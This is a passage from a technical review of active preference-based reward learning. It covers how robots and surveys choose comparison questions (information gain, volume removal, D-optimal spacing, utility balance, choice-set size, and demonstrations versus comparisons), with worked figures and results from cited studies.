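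People presumably differ in what they can perceive, so the researchers simulated users with thresholds between 0 and 2 and told the learner only that the threshold δ was not negative. Learning was slower than with a known threshold but faster than with forced choices. In a separate test, the learner discarded every "About Equal" answer and did worse in three of the four simulated tasks. The button therefore helps partly because the answer itself is informative, not only because it prevents mistakes.

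### Tests with simulated users

*Asking Easy Questions* compared the two criteria in four simulated tasks: an abstract linear system with a six-dimensional state, Driver, a robot that tosses a capsule into baskets (Tosser), and a Fetch robot arm reaching past an obstacle. For each task, the researchers drew 100 random weight vectors as the users' true preferences. They measured learning by the average cosine of the angle between the true weights and samples from the learner's belief, which is 1 when every sample points in the same direction as the true weights.

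Choosing pairs by information gain led to faster learning in all four tasks, with and without the "About Equal" button. It also led to fewer wrong answers, meaning choices of the option with the lower true reward. The table gives the average number of wrong answers per simulated user, with the number of "About Equal" answers in brackets.

| Task | Information gain, forced choice | Volume removal, forced choice | Information gain, with "About Equal" | Volume removal, with "About Equal" |
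|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 2.8 | 6.0 | 1.1 (6.3) | 2.8 (11.4) |
| Driver | 3.5 | 5.3 | 1.7 (9.0) | 2.2 (11.0) |
| Tosser | 3.3 | 5.6 | 1.3 (8.8) | 2.0 (10.7) |
| Fetch | 3.5 | 5.1 | 1.6 (9.1) | 2.1 (11.3) |

The difference was largest in the early questions, when a wrong answer can misdirect later questions. Pairs chosen at random produced only slightly more wrong answers than information gain did, so most of the gap in the table comes from volume removal favoring hard questions rather than information gain favoring easy ones.

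The researchers repeated the comparison with an optimiser that could construct any trajectory, in case the result depended on the fixed list of 500,000 candidates. They left out Fetch because the optimiser needed too much computation there. Information gain again performed better in the other three tasks.

The simulated users' mistakes followed the learner's choice model exactly, so these results are good evidence that information gain is the better criterion when that model is right. They don't show how well it works when the model is wrong.

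An earlier experiment from outside robotics supports the same conclusion. In *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations*, Golovin, Krause and Ray (2010) compared ways of choosing questions to identify which of four economic theories best describes how a person chooses between gambles. Each question offered two lotteries with payoffs of −10, 0 or 10 dollars. With 1,000 simulated choosers who made Boltzmann-style errors, choosing questions by information gain identified the right theory more often than choosing them at random. Picking the question with the least predictable answer did significantly worse than random. So did generalized binary search, a close relative of volume removal that picks the question expected to eliminate the most probability.

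### Tests with people

In the user study in *Asking Easy Questions*, 15 people answered questions about Driver and Tosser, and 12 answered questions about a physical Fetch robot. In each task, participants answered 30 forced-choice questions, 15 from each criterion, shuffled so that they could not tell which criterion had produced which question. After each question, they rated how easy it was on a seven-point scale and said whether they could tell the options apart.

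Participants found the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks (p < 0.005). Volume removal also produced more pairs that people could not tell apart, but the difference was statistically significant only in Driver and Tosser, not on the physical Fetch robot. At the end of the two simulated tasks, participants watched one trajectory optimised for each set of learned weights and preferred the one based on information gain (p < 0.05). The researchers skipped this comparison for Fetch because computing the trajectories would have taken too long.

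The rating of the final trajectories is the more important result because it bears on whether the robot learned the right thing. It also has less evidence behind it, with only one rating per task from each of 15 people. Before answering, participants ranked the features by importance to encourage consistent answers, which may have made them behave more like the model than they otherwise would. No one tested the "About Equal" button on people, since all the human participants had to choose one of the two options.

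Easy questions can also have a drawback. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020), a journal article that extends this work, mentions a later finding by Habibian and colleagues that such questions may lead people to think the robot hasn't understood what it has in fact learned. The criterion doesn't account for how questions affect a person's view of the robot.

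### What looking one question ahead can guarantee

The loop above greedily picks the best next question without accounting for later ones. Finding the best whole sequence is NP-hard in general, so some shortcut is unavoidable, and it would be useful to know how much worse the greedy sequence is than the best one.

The usual argument relies on submodularity, which Golovin and Krause (2011) describe as diminishing returns: adding an item to a small set helps more than adding it to a larger set that contains the small one. A classic 1978 theorem shows that if this condition holds and adding items never lowers the value, a greedy choice of k items achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the value of the best k items. Information gain is submodular when the answers are independent given the hidden quantity, a result that *Probably Approximately Correct Greedy Maximization with Efficient Bounds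 on Information Gain* (2016) credits to Krause and Guestrin. In reward inference, this independence means that once we fix the person's reward function, knowing about an error on one question does not help predict errors on the next.

*Asking Easy Questions* used this argument to claim that greedily chosen questions give at least 1 − ε times as much information as the best sequence if the learner asks ln(1/ε) times as many. Guaranteeing 95% of the information would take about three times as many questions.

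But the 1978 theorem applies to sets of items fixed in advance, whereas the learner here picks each question after seeing the earlier answers. To cover that case, diminishing returns would have to hold after every possible answer, a stronger property called adaptive submodularity. Information gain doesn't have this property, because a surprising answer can make the next question more valuable.

In the worked example at β = 1, a learner that is already 90% sure of the first reward function can expect to gain 0.19 bits from asking "A or B?". If the person gives the expected answer, A, the expected gain from repeating the question falls to 0.03 bits. If the person gives the surprising answer, B, it rises to 0.47 bits. The average over both answers, weighted by their probability, is 0.12 bits, so returns still diminish on average, as submodularity requires.

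Bıyık and colleagues withdraw the claim in their 2020 journal article, writing that information gain "is only submodular, but not adaptive submodular", and so has no theoretical guarantee. They add that the guarantee for volume removal implies little about learning, because it counts mass removed from the unnormalised belief. For example, a learner that kept showing identical options would satisfy the bound by removing half the remaining mass each time, but it would never learn anything.

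Greedy selection still has weaker guarantees. Golovin and colleagues review the case without noise, where it needs on average at most ln(1/p) + 1 times as many questions as the best strategy, where p is the prior probability of the least likely hypothesis. With 1,000 equally likely hypotheses, the factor is about 8, and doing better than a logarithmic factor is NP-hard. For noisy answers, *Sequential Information Maximization* (2015) proves that greedy selection is near-optimal when the noise leaves the possible outcomes sufficiently distinguishable. It also gives examples in which the outcomes are too hard to distinguish and the greedy learner fails to pick informative tests. A person choosing between nearly equal trajectories seems closer to the second case, although the theorem was not written to describe human choices.

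### When greedy information gain does badly

Golovin and colleagues construct a case in which greedy selection fails by a wide margin. There are 1,024 classes, each containing two hypotheses, version 0 and version 1. The learner only wants to know the class. One test reveals the version, and ten others each reveal whether a different binary digit of the class number matches the version. Together these eleven tests identify the class. The learner can also use slower tests that each check a single class, such as whether it is number 37.

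Before the version is known, a digit test is equally likely to give either result for every class, so its expected information gain about the class is zero. The version test also has zero gain because its result does not depend on the class. A greedy learner therefore assigns no value to any of these eleven tests and checks the classes one by one, which takes more than 500 tests on average.

The trap arises when a hidden quantity affects many answers and the score leaves that quantity out. If the score measured information about class and version together, every digit test would score a full bit from the start.

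Something similar could happen in reward inference. If there is an even chance that a participant has misunderstood which button means "left", any single comparison has zero expected information gain about the reward, because the answer could mean a preference for either option. A practice question that checks the buttons also has zero gain about the reward. A person designing the study would ask it first, but a greedy learner that scores only information about the weights would not.

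One remedy is to have the learner seek information about the hidden quantity too. In its simulations with unknown thresholds, *Asking Easy Questions* scores information about ω and δ jointly. The researchers did this to save computation, and they expected it to reduce performance somewhat because δ is of no interest in itself. Another advantage is that answers are independent given both quantities, which submodularity requires.

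Golovin and colleagues fix this with a different score. Their algorithm, EC², links every two hypotheses that belong to different classes and picks the test expected to cut the most links, weighted by probability. This score is adaptive submodular, so the algorithm's cost is guaranteed to be at most 2 ln(1/p) + 1 times that of the best strategy, even when questions depend on earlier answers. The guarantee is for finding the decision that the learner would reach after running every test. *Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests* (2016) points out that noise may leave some links uncut even after the learner has used every test.

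In the lottery experiment, a faster approximation of EC² beat information gain when the parameters of each economic theory were known, but did marginally worse when they were uncertain. The worst case for information gain is real, but it took a carefully built example to produce it, and information gain remained competitive in an actual questionnaire.

### When to stop asking

Every question takes the person's time. *Asking Easy Questions* gives each query a cost c(Q), in the same units as information, and picks the query with the largest EIG(Q) − c(Q). The learner stops when this difference is negative for every query. The paper presents this rule as optimal in a theorem, which Bıyık and colleagues keep in the journal article.

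The proof relies on submodularity, which implies that any longer series of questions gains at most the sum of the information each question would gain if the learner asked it now. Each of those gains, minus the question's cost, is at most the value of the best single question, which is negative. So the whole series has a negative value, and the learner should stop.

This is sound for a series fixed in advance, but it has the same gap as the greedy guarantee. Suppose the learner with a belief of 0.9 has only one question, "A or B?", which it can repeat at a penalty of 0.20 bits each time. The expected gain from asking once is 0.19 bits, so under the rule the learner stops. It could instead ask once, stop if the answer is A, and ask again if it is B. It would ask again about one time in five, and the second answer would then be worth 0.47 bits. This plan gains 0.28 bits on average for an average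 penalty of 0.24, so it is worth following even though the rule excludes it.

The rule can err only by stopping too early, particularly when the learner is confident and a surprising answer would be worth following up. It never continues when it should have stopped, because when the best question has a positive value, asking it and then stopping is better than stopping at once.

In simulations of all four tasks, the rule ended the interview close to the point where total gain minus total cost peaked. The researchers had set the size of the cost by tuning it on 100 other simulated users, not by measuring what people's time is worth. They tuned it so that the value of the next question would reach zero around the point where learning levelled off. One version of the cost was also lower for pairs that differ mainly in a single feature, on the theory that people find them easier to interpret.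 Anyone who applies the rule to real people still has to decide how many bits of information justify a minute of a person's time.

### Batches and more flexible rewards

Waiting for the next question can frustrate people more than answering it. In a study that used volume removal with a Fetch robot, Bıyık and colleagues report that each query took about 45 seconds to generate and that several participants complained. In *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Bıyık and Sadigh (2018) had already proposed generating several queries at a time to shorten the wait. The learner then can't use the first answer in a batch to improve the second question. It also has to score the batch as a whole, since the ten pairs that score best individually may be ten versions of the same question. But a batch is a set fixed in advance, so the 63% guarantee does apply within it if the learner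 builds it greedily by joint information gain.

Later work also relaxed the assumption that the reward is linear. A single weight on speed can represent "faster is better" or "slower is better", but it can't represent a liking for moderate speed unless a designer supplies a feature for it. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2020) replaces the weights with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions that can curve to fit the person's answers. A pair no longer cuts a space of weights with a plane, but the learner can still score it with the answer form.

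## How different the options should be, and how many to offer

People answer more reliably when the options differ more, so making the options as different as possible works well while it is unclear which one the person will prefer. Once the direction of a preference is known and the aim is to measure its strength, options that are too different are nearly as uninformative as identical ones, because all the reward functions still under consideration predict the same answer. Survey designers worked out how different the options should be about two decades before roboticists began choosing comparisons for their robots.

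### The best spacing for a single weight

Suppose two routes differ only in travel time. Route A is faster by Ψ minutes, and the person values each minute saved at ω. With β = 1, they pick A with probability p = 1 / (1 + exp(−ωΨ)).

Fisher information, the measure of how precisely an answer pins down ω, is the average squared slope of the answer's log-probability as ω changes. The slope is (1 − p)Ψ if the person picks A and −pΨ if they pick B. Weighting each square by its probability gives

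I(ω) = p · (1 − p)²Ψ² + (1 − p) · p²Ψ² = p(1 − p) · Ψ².

After n answers, the variance of a good estimate of ω is roughly 1 / (n · I(ω)).

The factor p(1 − p) is largest when the person is equally likely to pick either route, which happens when the routes are almost the same, while Ψ² grows as the routes become more different. Both affect how well the learner can estimate ω from repeated answers. To do so, it would count how often the person picks A, convert the count into log-odds and divide by Ψ. A larger Ψ shrinks any error in the log-odds, but if the person almost never picks B, the learner has too few such picks to estimate the odds well.

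If u = ωΨ is the difference in reward, the information is u² · p(1 − p) / ω². The table gives the information for ω = 1.

| Difference in reward, u | Chance of picking the better option | p(1 − p) | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.250 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.235 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 0.42 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.076 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.045 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.018 | 0.28 |

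The maximum is at u · tanh(u/2) = 2, which gives u ≈ 2.4. The best pair is therefore one where the person would choose the same option about 92% of the time. Any pair where this share is between 88% and 95% gives up less than a tenth of the maximum information.

*Anything You Can Do, We Can Do Better*, by Toner, Grant-Muller and colleagues, derived this result for surveys of travellers. The usual advice at the time was to include "marginal" choices, where the respondent is close to indifferent, because they were thought most informative. The economist Gunn had concluded in 1981 that choices near 50/50 were undesirable, but few survey designers adopted his conclusion.

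The designer needs a guess at the weight ω to find the spacing that makes ωΨ equal 2.4. The resulting pair yields 58% of the information the best pair would if the true weight is half the guess, and 42% if it is double. Spacing the options too widely therefore loses more information than spacing them too closely by the same factor, which fits the advice from Toner and colleagues to assume somewhat larger weights than one expects.

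### D-optimal designs and expected information gain

With several weights, Fisher information becomes a matrix. For a series of pairs it is

M = Σ p(1 − p) · ΨΨᵀ,

where Ψ is now the list of feature differences in each pair and the sum runs over pairs. The inverse of M approximates the covariance of the estimated weights. The learner's uncertainty then forms an ellipsoid around its estimate, and the volume of the ellipsoid falls as the determinant of M rises. A D-optimal design is one that maximises this determinant. It does not depend on the units of the features, so switching from minutes to hours leaves the best design unchanged.

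The information matrix for a single pair has a determinant of zero if there are two or more weights, because the pair carries information in only one direction. The determinant criterion therefore applies to a whole questionnaire, or to a new question added to earlier information. Some designers add up the diagonal of the matrix instead. *Properties of using Fisher information gain for Bayesian design of experiments* (2020) describes a criterion of this type, which works even when the matrix has no inverse. However, ten questions about speed can score well on it even if they reveal nothing about clearance.

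D-optimality is closely related to expected information gain. A normally distributed belief with covariance Σ₀ has an entropy of ½ · log₂ det(Σ₀) plus a constant. If the answers add M to the inverse of the covariance, the gain is

EIG = ½ · log₂ [det(Σ₀⁻¹ + M) / det(Σ₀⁻¹)].

Since the learner cannot change Σ₀, maximising the gain means maximising the determinant of the updated matrix. *cvxoptdes* (2026), a paper on design software, shows that this equivalence is exact for linear regression with a normal prior. For choices, it is an approximation that improves as answers accumulate. *On a Multiplicative Algorithm for Computing Bayesian D-optimal Designs* (2010) describes the log-determinant, averaged over the prior, as a large-sample version of Lindley's measure. *Asymptotic optimality of myopic information-based strategies for Bayesian adaptive estimation* (2015) similarly proves that greedy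 learners' questions become D-optimal in the long run.

The approximation can be very good even for one question. Suppose a minute is worth either 1 or 2 to the person, with equal probability, so the belief has mean 1.5 and variance 0.25. A spacing of 1.6 minutes makes u equal 2.4 at the mean, and the formula gives ½ · log₂(1 + 0.25 · 0.195), or 0.034 bits. Calculating the expected gain directly also gives 0.034 bits. This spacing is close to the best one. A spacing of half a minute would yield 0.010 bits, and four minutes would yield 0.008.

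The 92% rule breaks down when the learner doesn't know the direction of the preference. If the weight is equally likely to be +1 or −1, its mean is zero, and p calculated at that mean is one half for any spacing. Fisher information is then Ψ²/4, which grows without limit as the options move further apart. At Ψ = 2 the formula gives 0.50 bits, close to the true 0.47. At Ψ = 10 it gives 2.35 bits, although an answer to a two-option question can't carry more than one. The rule is therefore better suited to the later part of an interview. At the start, wide spacing does no harm as long as the person takes both options seriously.

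Choice probabilities depend on the unknown weights, so a D-optimal design for choices is only locally optimal, meaning optimal for one assumed set of weights (Röttger, Kahle and Schwabe, 2022, *Optimal Designs for Discrete Choice Models via Graph Laplacians*). The usual remedy is to pick the design that performs best on average over a prior on the weights. Mao, Kessels and van der Zanden (2024), in *Constructing Bayesian Optimal Designs for Discrete Choice Experiments by Simulated Annealing*, search for such designs with an algorithm that changes one feature of one option at a time and sometimes accepts a worse design to avoid getting stuck at a local peak.

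### Balanced options when the levels are fixed

Many features have only a few fixed levels. A laptop bag, for example, either has a handle or doesn't. The designer can only rearrange these levels among the options, so Ψ² has an upper limit for each feature, and p(1 − p) is the factor left to improve. It is largest when the person is equally likely to choose either option. To achieve this, the designer gives each option a different advantage, for example by offering a bag with a handle and a bag with a pocket. Unlike two nearly identical bags, these have very different features and are close only in total reward.

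Huber and Zwerina (1996), in *The Importance of Utility Balance in Efficient Choice Designs*, call this utility balance ("utility" is the survey literature's word for reward). Earlier designers had planned their questions as if every weight were zero, in which case all pairs look balanced. Huber and Zwerina started from reasonable guesses at the weights and swapped or relabelled feature levels to bring the options' rewards closer. They traded balance off against three other principles:

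- Orthogonality: the levels of different features vary independently, so the analyst can separate their effects.
- Level balance: each level of a feature appears equally often.
- Minimal overlap: options in the same set share as few levels as possible.

Overlap matters because a feature with the same level in both options has Ψ = 0 and adds nothing to the matrix. The method cut the number of respondents needed for a given precision by 10–50% when applied to five designs. The reduction was smaller but still substantial when the guesses at the weights were badly wrong.

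The recommended targets of 92% and 50% are limiting cases of one calculation. Suppose there are m weights, m − 1 features have only two levels, and one feature, such as price, can take any value. If the fixed features and the direction of the preference vary independently across questions, the determinant of M is proportional to [p(1 − p)]^m · u², because every weight contributes a factor of p(1 − p) but only the free feature contributes u². The best difference in reward, u, then satisfies u · tanh(u/2) = 2/m, so the options should be closer in total reward when there are more weights to learn. People should pick the better option 92% of the time with one weight, 82% with two, 74% with four and 67% with eight.

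### What happened when people answered widely spaced pairs

In the summer of 1996, Toner and colleagues tested their rule on staff at the University of Leeds. Each questionnaire had nine comparisons between parking options that differed in annual cost, time spent searching for a space and walking time. One version used a standard orthogonal design, and the other used pairs designed so that about 92% of respondents would choose the same option. In theory, the new pairs would raise the t-ratios of the three weights (the estimates divided by their standard errors) by 48% to 106%, where quadrupling the sample would raise them by about 100%.

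The standard version had 121 respondents and the new one had 152. After adjustment for sample size, the new version's t-ratios were 4% higher for cost, 24% higher for searching and 47% higher for walking. This improvement was much smaller than predicted.

The weights from the new design were also only about a third as large as those from the standard one, and the model fitted the answers less well. Weak preferences and frequent mistakes both make the weights smaller, but the respondents to the two designs were similar, which suggests that the new design drew noisier answers. The fitted weights imply that people would pick the better option between 56% and 83% of the time in eight of the nine pairs, well short of 92%. The researchers suggest that respondents may have struggled with unrounded numbers or found some offers too extreme to take seriously. The analysis also fitted one set of weights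 to everybody, so disagreement among the staff would look like error.

Unrestricted optimisation produces strange offers. Clark and Toner (1997), in *Application of Advanced Stated Preference Design Methodology*, started from nine questions in which travellers could save 10 to 20 minutes by paying 15 to 40 pence more. The optimised version offered trades such as 96 minutes for £1.69. Such trades give a very precise estimate of the ratio between the weights on time and money, because two large amounts nearly cancel. The t-ratio for the value of time rose from 3.7 to 12.9. When Clark and Toner limited the differences to less than £1 and at most 50 minutes, it reached only 5.7. The Leeds results cast doubt on whether respondents would answer the larger trades as reliably as the model assumes.

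### Adaptive balance and the winner's curse

Hauser and Toubia (2005), in *The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis*, found a different problem with balanced questions. Conjoint analysis is a market research method that estimates how much customers value each feature of a product. ACA, one of its most popular programs, shows a respondent two products and asks them to rate how strongly they prefer one to the other. It then picks the next pair to be as close as possible in value to that respondent, based on their answers so far.

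For example, suppose two features have true weights of 30 and 20, and every rating contains random error. The first question compares a product that has only the first feature with a product that has only the second, and the answer gives an estimate of the difference between the weights. To balance the second question, the program compares a product with neither feature to a product with only the feature that now seems less valuable. The new answer gives an unbiased estimate of that feature's weight. The program then estimates the other weight by adding the difference from the first question. That difference tends to be too large, because the error in the first answer is more likely to have favoured whichever feature came out ahead.

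When errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 20, both weights come out about 7 points too high on average. That is 23% of the larger weight and 35% of the smaller one, so the smaller weight gains relative to the larger. Hauser and Toubia compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to have overestimated the prize. Similarly, the learner tends to have overestimated the balance of the pair that looks most balanced.

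Hauser and Toubia simulated 1,000 respondents who valued ten features at 10, 20 and so on up to 100. Each respondent answered 20 questions with errors of the size just described. The estimates were 18% too high for the smallest value and 12% too high for the largest. This bias is modest, but it can change a decision. Customers in the simulation would pay $150 for one feature, but the estimate was $142, so a company facing a cost of $145 would wrongly leave it out. The bias disappeared when they kept the same questions but drew new random errors for the answers, which shows that it came from the link between earlier errors and later questions.

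The field data come from a study of a laptop bag with nine optional features and two prices. The researchers randomly assigned 88 people to fixed orthogonal questions and 80 to questions picked by ACA. Average weights were 42% larger in the ACA group. On average, people in that group appeared willing to pay $28 for a handle, compared with $16 in the other group, so a company thinking of charging $20 would decide differently depending on which estimate it used. These data fit the theory only loosely. Small weights tended to be inflated more, but the correlation was far from significant, and estimates for three of the features were lower in the ACA group. Some of the difference may also come from people using the whole rating scale regardless of which pair they were rating, an explanation that other researchers had proposed.

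Adaptive balance also did not add the precision that might have justified the bias. The information from a rating of the difference between two products has no p(1 − p) factor, so a balanced pair is no more informative than an unbalanced one with the same feature differences. If every pair were perfectly balanced, doubling all the weights would leave every expected rating at zero, so the analyst could not estimate the size of the weights. In simulation, ACA's questions were 26.5% less efficient than a fixed orthogonal design. In the laptop bag study, answers to them contained 16% more error.

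### Why choices escape much of the problem

Choice questions do have the p(1 − p) factor, so balance can make them more informative. In *The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis Technical Appendix* (2004), Hauser and Toubia analyse a two-option choice in which one feature can vary freely. The best question is never exactly balanced, but the difference in reward between its options shrinks as people answer more accurately. With a single weight, the best value of β · ωΨ is always 2.4, so doubling β halves the best spacing, and the person still chooses the higher-reward option 92% of the time.

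Many balanced choice designs also avoid the winner's curse because they do not adapt to each respondent. The designer estimates weights from a pilot survey and uses them to plan the questions everyone gets, so a respondent's own errors can't influence what they are asked. Hauser and Toubia tested one algorithm that does adapt choice questions to individuals, using 200 simulated respondents who each answered 16 questions with four options. In this simulation, the algorithm's errors showed no significant relative bias compared with fixed questions, and its efficiency was 3% higher.

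Bayesian learners have a more general protection. The learner picks each question using only earlier answers, which its belief already includes, so it doesn't need to correct for how it picked the question. If the prior and the choice model are right, the estimates will not be too high on average. This protection fails if the learner picks questions using information that the estimate leaves out. In Hauser and Toubia's main simulation, for example, respondents first rated every feature directly, and ACA used those ratings to pick pairs, but the final estimates ignored them.

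Pooling answers from different people can introduce another bias, even if nobody makes mistakes. In the two-feature example, the second question asks each person about the feature they value less, so averaging those answers across people will underestimate the value of both features. In a simulation with ten features and varied preferences, pooled estimates were 41% too low. A system that learns one reward function from many users would need to model the differences between them before using questions tailored to each user.

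### What noise leaves of a larger set

A choice among four options can provide up to 2 bits of information, compared with 1 bit for a choice between two. Ranking all four can provide up to log₂ 24, or about 4.6 bits, because there are 24 possible rankings.

To see how much information remains despite the person's mistakes, consider four options worth 0, 1, 2 and 3. The learner knows these values but not which option has which, and all 24 arrangements are equally likely. The person ranks the options by trying to pick the best, then the best of those left, and so on, following the Boltzmann model each time.

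| Answer | Ceiling (bits) | Gain at β = 0.5 | Gain at β = 1 | Gain at β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better of two | 1 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.85 |
| Best of four | 2 | 0.20 | 0.63 | 1.70 |
| Full ranking of four | 4.6 | 0.49 | 1.40 | 3.74 |

At β = 1, each of the three formats yields about a third of its maximum information. Picking the best of four options gives about 1.8 times as much information as comparing a pair, and ranking all four gives nearly four times as much. Of the ranking's 1.40 bits, the first pick supplies 0.63, the second 0.50 and the last 0.26. The later picks are useful because they compare options that would otherwise only have lost to the favourite.

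Larger sets can also inform the learner about more features at once. For a set of any size, the Fisher matrix is the covariance of the features across the options, with each option weighted by the probability that the person picks it. K options can give information in up to K − 1 directions of weight space, so a pair gives it in only one. A single choice among three routes that differ in speed and clearance can inform the learner about both weights, provided that the routes' feature values don't lie on a line.

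If the options do lie on a line, adding the third may even reduce the information from each choice. Suppose the person is nearly indifferent between a slow route and a fast one, and the designer adds a route of medium speed. Each route then gets a third of the choices, so the variance of the chosen speed falls by a third, and so does the information about the weight the person gives to speed. Neutral options dilute information in the same way.

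### Asking a designer to choose among reward functions

In the comparisons so far, people judged behaviour. In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) instead ask a designer to pick from a small set of reward functions. Their work extends inverse reward design, which learns only from the designer's finished reward function and treats it as a choice from all those they could have written. That choice shows which reward function leads to the best behaviour in the training environment, but little about how the designer would rank the others.

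In their example, Alice is designing a reward function for a flight-booking assistant. She wants cheap flights but would pay $5 more to avoid a layover and $3 more to avoid flying overnight. She adjusts the reward function until the assistant buys her favourite flight in the training environment, a direct daytime flight for $7. The assistant never picked a direct overnight flight during training, so she forgets to penalise overnight flights, and it later buys one. To prevent this, the learner could have offered her two reward functions, one leading to a $6 overnight flight and the other to an $8 daytime flight. She would have chosen the $8 flight, which is evidence that she dislikes overnight travel. If the $7 flight had been available, she would have picked it again and revealed nothing new.

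The learner interprets each answer with a Boltzmann model, in which a reward function's appeal is the true reward of the behaviour it leads to in training. It picks the set with the highest expected information gain. Mindermann and colleagues propose two types of query:

- A discrete query offers a handful of complete reward functions. The program starts with one from a random pool of 100 and keeps adding whichever raises the expected gain most.
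- A feature query fixes most of the weights and lets the designer set the rest, perhaps with sliders that show the resulting behaviour. The program picks which weights to leave free and can also optimise the fixed ones.

To score a feature query, the program considers nine values if one weight is free, five values per weight if two are free, and three values per weight if three are free. An answer can therefore provide at most 3.2 to 4.8 bits of information, because the query represents 9, 25 or 27 reward functions, but the designer doesn't have to read through a list of them.

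The researchers tested both types with simulated designers in two environments. In one, an assistant picked from 100 flights with 20 features each. In the other, an agent moved through a grid with 20 hot or cold objects, which it should approach or avoid. After each of 20 queries, they measured how much reward an agent lost in 100 new environments when it planned with the learner's average reward function.

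One experiment compared randomly assembled sets of different sizes with the full set of 10,000 reward functions. Larger sets did better on the first query. After as few as five queries, small sets were doing better than the full set, because a designer who can always choose their favourite gives much the same answer every time. If the designer answers perfectly, queries using the full set can only identify that favourite, whereas repeated comparisons between pairs could eventually reveal the designer's complete ranking. Mindermann and colleagues suggest starting with large sets and moving to smaller ones.

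Choosing the sets actively worked much better than choosing them at random, and the advantage grew as less uncertainty remained. Building sets one reward function at a time worked as well as searching through 10,000 random sets. Larger actively chosen discrete queries led to substantially smaller total losses over the interview. Feature queries worked well with only one free weight. They also let the learner recover rewards with hundreds of interactions between features, although every reward function it asked about was a simple weighted sum.

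The advantage of larger discrete queries depends on the assumption that people answer them as well as small ones, which the researchers call unrealistic. They had no human participants and propose user studies as a next step.

### Information per minute

Differences in time and error rates can change which format is best. In the four-option example at β = 1, a pair that takes ten seconds yields the same information per minute as a pick from four that takes 18 seconds or a ranking that takes 39. If the harder task lowered the person's β to 0.7, a pick from four would yield no more than a pair does at β = 1. A ranking would still yield more than that pair even at β = 0.5, with 0.49 bits compared with 0.36.

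The best type of question also depends on what takes up the person's time. If they spend most of it watching videos of a robot, the time depends on the number of options. A pair yields 0.18 bits per video, a pick from four 0.16 and a ranking of four 0.35, so once someone has watched four videos it makes sense to ask for the full order. If they spend most of it weighing options against each other, the time depends on the number of comparisons. Finding the best of four takes three comparisons, and sorting them can take five. A pair yields 0.36 bits per comparison, a pick from four 0.21 and a ranking 0.28, so pairs are better when the options are short and easy to read but the trade-offs are difficult. These figures apply to the first question, and later pairs from the same four options would add less.

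According to Toner and colleagues, researchers running transport surveys first used ratings and rankings, then found choices between two options more satisfactory, typically giving each respondent 8 to 16 of them. This is a judgement from experience, and it doesn't separate the effects of errors, time and fatigue.

Harder comparisons also take longer. Hauser and Toubia cite a theory by Steven Shugan that the effort of comparing two options is inversely proportional to the square of the difference in their reward. Dividing the Fisher information by that effort changes the best pair from one where people choose the better option 92% of the time to one where they do so 98% of the time, because people can answer more easy questions in the same time. Reading time doesn't depend on difficulty, so including it would move the optimum back towards 92%.

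Harder questions could still be worth the time if people answered them more carefully. Hauser and Toubia also cite a study of choice surveys by Haaijer and colleagues, who suggest that people spend longer on balanced sets and make fewer errors as a result. In *Asking Easy Questions*, however, people comparing robot trajectories more often failed to tell the options apart when they found the question harder. Extra thought may help people make a balanced choice between two clearly described products but not between two almost identical videos.

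## Demonstrations and comparisons as large and small choice sets

Demonstrations have the largest choice sets in common use. A person who steers a robot through 25 moves, with four directions available at each, picks one of 4²⁵ possible sequences. That choice could provide up to 50 bits of information, while the answer to a comparison can provide only one. Early work found that demonstrations teach a robot more at first and that comparisons are better for refining what it has learned. Ghosal and colleagues later showed that this order depends on how reliably people choose. If people make many mistakes, a comparison can teach the robot more than a demonstration from the start.

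### The case for starting with demonstrations

Jeon and colleagues compared the two formats in simulation. A learner inferred how much a person values the red, green and blue in the squares of a 25-by-25 grid. One version could ask only for demonstrations between a given start and goal, another only for comparisons between two paths, and a third for either. The researchers ran ten rounds for each of 50 true reward functions and tested the results in grids the learner had not seen. Demonstrations ruled out many reward functions in the first rounds but few after that, while comparisons ruled out fewer at a time but more in the end. The version that could use both learned quickly and finished with a precise estimate. The designers of two earlier systems, one for Atari games and one for motion planning, had chosen by hand to use demonstrations first and comparisons second.

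The simulated people never made mistakes, which favours demonstrations. An error-free demonstration shows that one path is at least as good as every alternative, so it gives as much information as many comparisons. Repeating it adds nothing, however, just as simulated designers who could always pick their favourite reward function kept giving much the same answer. The selection rule also slightly favoured demonstrations, because it scored them by the average number of reward functions that would remain, but scored comparisons by the worst-case number.

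Bıyık and colleagues gave a theoretical argument for the same order. By the chain rule, the total information about the weights ω from demonstrations and answers is

I(ω; demonstrations) + I(ω; answers | demonstrations).

The robot can't choose what the person demonstrates, so the first term is the same whenever the demonstrations arrive. But it can pick better questions after seeing them. Suppose it doesn't know whether a person cares about speed or about clearance. If a demonstration shows which one matters, all the later questions can be about that feature, whereas a robot that asks its questions first will ask some about the wrong one.

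This argument is sound for a single question. For a series, the proof assumes that greedily chosen questions gain at least as much in total as the questions the robot would have asked without the demonstrations, and greedy selection doesn't guarantee that. More importantly, the theorem takes the demonstrations as given. A designer can use it to decide when to use demonstrations that people will provide anyway, but not whether to ask for a demonstration or a comparison. Bıyık and colleagues note that if a robot can request several kinds of feedback, the best order may depend on how informative and how burdensome each kind is.

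In their simulations of four tasks, the learner's estimates were consistently but only slightly better when it received one demonstration before asking its questions rather than after. Having a demonstration at all mattered much more. In another experiment, a learner with one demonstration and ten comparisons did as well as a learner without demonstrations that used 30 comparisons in the Driver simulation, 35 in Lunar Lander and 20 with a Fetch robot arm, so one demonstration saved between 10 and 25 questions.

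Starting with three demonstrations instead of one improved learning in Driver and Lunar Lander but slowed it with the Fetch arm, although three were still better than none. The researchers attribute the slowdown to the difficulty of producing good demonstrations for the arm. Poor demonstrations led the learner to assign high probability to the wrong weights, and it then needed comparisons to correct them.

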